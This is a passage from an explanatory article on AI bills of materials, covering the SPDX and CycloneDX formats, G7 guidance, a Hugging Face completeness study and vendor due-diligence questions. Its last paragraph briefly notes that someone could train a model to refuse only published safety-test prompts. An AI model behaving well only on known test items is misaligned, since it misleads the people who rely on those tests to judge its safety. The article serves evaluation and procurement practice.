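The insurer could keep all this in a spreadsheet, but with an AI bill of materials for each model, a program could search hundreds of models for any derived from a flawed one. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. Both were first used to list ordinary software components.

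A CycloneDX entry can include a model's name, version, licence, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. Parents go under `pedigree.ancestors`. Here is a short entry for the insurer's model, with the commit identifiers cut to seven characters:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "hexmoor/Alder-8B-Claims",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/hexmoor/Alder-8B-Claims@4e1f9a2",
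  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "alder/Alder-8B-Instruct",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/alder/Alder-8B-Instruct@c07ab31"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The line marked `purl` is a package URL, a standard way to write a component's source and version. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, shows how to put the commit identifier there and how to identify one compressed file among several in a repository. But its example of a parent link names Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without a version, so a reader who copied it would record the parent's name but not which weights the fine-tuning started from. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* includes the parent's version number and a link to the parent's own bill of materials, which lets a program follow the chain further back.

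SPDX added its AI fields in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group with more than 90 contributors considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. The group made few of them compulsory because it put adoption ahead of completeness. The conformance rules specific to SPDX's AI profile cover only licences. Each model needs one licence as declared by its supplier and one as concluded by whoever wrote the record. A description of fine-tuning can go in the *informationAboutTraining* field, but that field accepts any text, so a program can't reliably compare one supplier's description with another's. Two records can therefore both be valid SPDX even if only one would help the insurer.

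The standard formats also don't hold everything an intake check produces. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* compared the fields of its risk-scanning framework with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found minimal overlap.

### What governments recommend

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on what an AI bill of materials should contain. ANSSI, France's agency, presents the guidance in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as what organisations can "reasonably" expect and says it is likely to change as AI develops. The list adds to the general software requirements, which agencies from several countries updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

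For each model, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends 13 elements, including an identifier, a producer, a hash, a licence and the kinds of training involved. The producer entry can list separate companies for the original training and the fine-tuning, so a record for Composer 2 could have named both Moonshot and Cursor. The parent model is an example under "model description", alongside capabilities and limitations, rather than a separate element, so a supplier could fill in the description without naming the parent. Suppliers can include security benchmarks but aren't asked to compare the results with the parent's. The agencies also state that the elements are not mandatory and that a bill of materials is not enough alone.

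Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that a list of "minimum elements" can't work as a minimum if nobody has to follow it. They also find some of the elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. Their shorter list gives lineage its own entry and separates the organisation that created a model from the one that supplied it. For a compressed copy of Google's Gemma, a buyer could then see both Google's name and the name of the account that made the copy.

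Their criticism is fair, and a separate entry for lineage would be an easy improvement. But a strict minimum would make valid records harder to produce, so fewer small publishers would produce them. The SPDX group kept its required fields few for this reason.

### Few complete records

Few organisations seem to use AI bills of materials so far. Ajibode and colleagues write that these records haven't been widely adopted. Friedman and Leiserson call practical use "nascent", though they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such records internally.

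Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how complete these records would be if everyone generated them automatically. They ran OWASP's generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and measured completeness using the generator's own score out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

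Even 54.3 is too high, because nearly every model received, before any deductions, 20 points for a correctly structured file and another 8 for basic metadata. The facts that an intake check needs were much rarer.

| Field | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

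Some of the gaps come from the generator. It found no intended uses or performance metrics in any of the 97,940 records, although Chen and colleagues found performance results for about one in six popular text models. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. The percentages therefore measure what the generator could extract, which is probably less than what uploaders published.

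None of the fields that the study counted records the parent model, which matters most here, so a fine-tune with no declared parent can also score as well as one with a full lineage. Many of the 269 models with the top score were compressed copies in the GGUF format. They may be good copies, but the score is not evidence of how they behave.

A team could decide which model cards to read first by checking for a licence, a named dataset and a linked paper. In the results, 28.6% of models with all three also had a safety-risk assessment, compared with 1.3% of models with none of them.

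A better generator would recover more of what uploaders wrote, but it couldn't add what they left out. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP AIBOM Generator* takes a model's name on Hugging Face and builds a record from the information in its repository. For Alder-8B-Claims, it could have copied the parent's name and "12,000 letters" into the right fields. It couldn't have recorded that another model wrote the letters, because hexmoor had told only the insurer, or that the fine-tune complied with 35 harmful requests, because nobody had tested it. If the generator copied the safety section from hexmoor's card, the record would include a misleading entry about tests of a different model.

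Friedman and Leiserson recommend recording such gaps as "known unknowns". An entry reading "training data: unknown, asked on 3 March, no reply" is more useful than a blank, which could also mean that nobody looked.

### Questions for a vendor that keeps its weights private

A customer of a hosted model can still run the behavioural tests, but for everything else it needs answers it can rely on. Before signing, it should ask:

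- Which released model, in which exact version, did the training start from? If it was a merge, which models went into it?
- Who did the further training, on what data, and for what purpose?
- On the same harmful requests and with the same settings, how often did the parent comply, and how often does the product?
- Which version will we receive, and how long before a change will you tell us?
- Can we test a new version, and stay on the old one until we have finished?
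- If someone finds a flaw in a parent model, how soon will you tell us whether your product descends from it?
- Which of these questions can't you answer?

The last question is the easiest to forget. A vendor that fine-tuned a community model may not know what went into that model, and a contract that penalizes every gap in the vendor's answers encourages it to guess. Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring suppliers to know what is in their products, answer questions about it and document what they don't know, but not prescribing a format. The payment card industry already has a similar rule requiring companies to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their software.

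Some vendors will refuse to name the parent because they consider it a trade secret. The customer could accept a narrower written statement, for example that no weights came from a particular developer or that the parent's licence permits this use. An outside assessor could also inspect the records and report only whether the statement is true. Friedman and Leiserson admit that relying on a supplier's word is a weakness, and point to contract law and the penalties for false claims as partial remedies. If an answer in a contract turns out to be false, the customer can act on it, which a vague sentence in a launch post doesn't allow.

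If the vendor won't answer even then, the customer can decide based on how risky the tool's use is. Test results alone may be enough for a tool that suggests meeting titles, but probably not for one that handles medical records, since the customer would never learn that a known flaw in the parent model affected it.

### Cost, delay and teams that avoid the process

The main objection to a check like the insurer's is that it takes too long. An engineer who can load a model with one command won't want to wait three weeks for approval. If the official route is slow, some teams will run the model on a personal account or buy a product with a similar model inside, and the organisation will know less about the models in use than it did without a process.

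A single modern graphics processor can generate the first round's 1,800 responses from models of this size in under an hour. People spend far longer writing prompts that fit the product, judging responses, waiting for hexmoor to reply and finding someone to approve the result. An organisation that wants a faster process should therefore reduce the time spent on those tasks before it cuts the number of prompts.

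A list of approved models saves the most time for ordinary projects. If three or four instruct models and a few fine-tunes have already passed the check, most teams can start the same day. The list needs exact versions, approved uses and review dates, or it will gradually fill with names that point to files nobody tested. An organisation can also enforce the list with a web gateway, such as the one Cisco sells, that blocks model downloads from sources the company hasn't approved. Blocking works better when the list includes models people want, because a determined team can get round a gateway.

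The amount of checking can also depend on what could go wrong. Oxford describes its controls as proportionate and requires a risk rating, but gives everyone the same checklist. An organisation could divide the work like this:

| Planned use | Checks before starting |
|---|---|
| Experiment on an isolated machine with made-up data | Named person, pinned version, safe file format, scan |
| Internal tool whose output staff always read | Also parent, licence, card and behavioural tests against the parent |
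| Product that customers use or that can act by itself | Also larger tests, attempts by specialists to break it, and approval from outside the team |

The checks in the first row take perhaps an hour, so engineers have little reason to avoid them. But an experiment can slowly become a product without anyone moving it to the next row. If the experiment's permission had an expiry date, after which the server stopped loading the model, somebody would have to decide whether to move it.

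Teams can also share results if they include the test conditions. If another department of the insurer wants to use Alder-8B-Claims for complaints, it can reuse the hashes, the scan, the evidence for the parent model and hexmoor's answer about the data. It has to repeat the behavioural tests because its system prompt and requests are different, but it can start from the first team's prompts. Sharing between companies would save more work, and publishing the file hash with the results would let others confirm that they have the same weights. Publishing every test prompt is riskier, since someone could train a model to refuse those 500 requests and little else. A company could publish the results and some of the prompts, and keep the rest for its next check.
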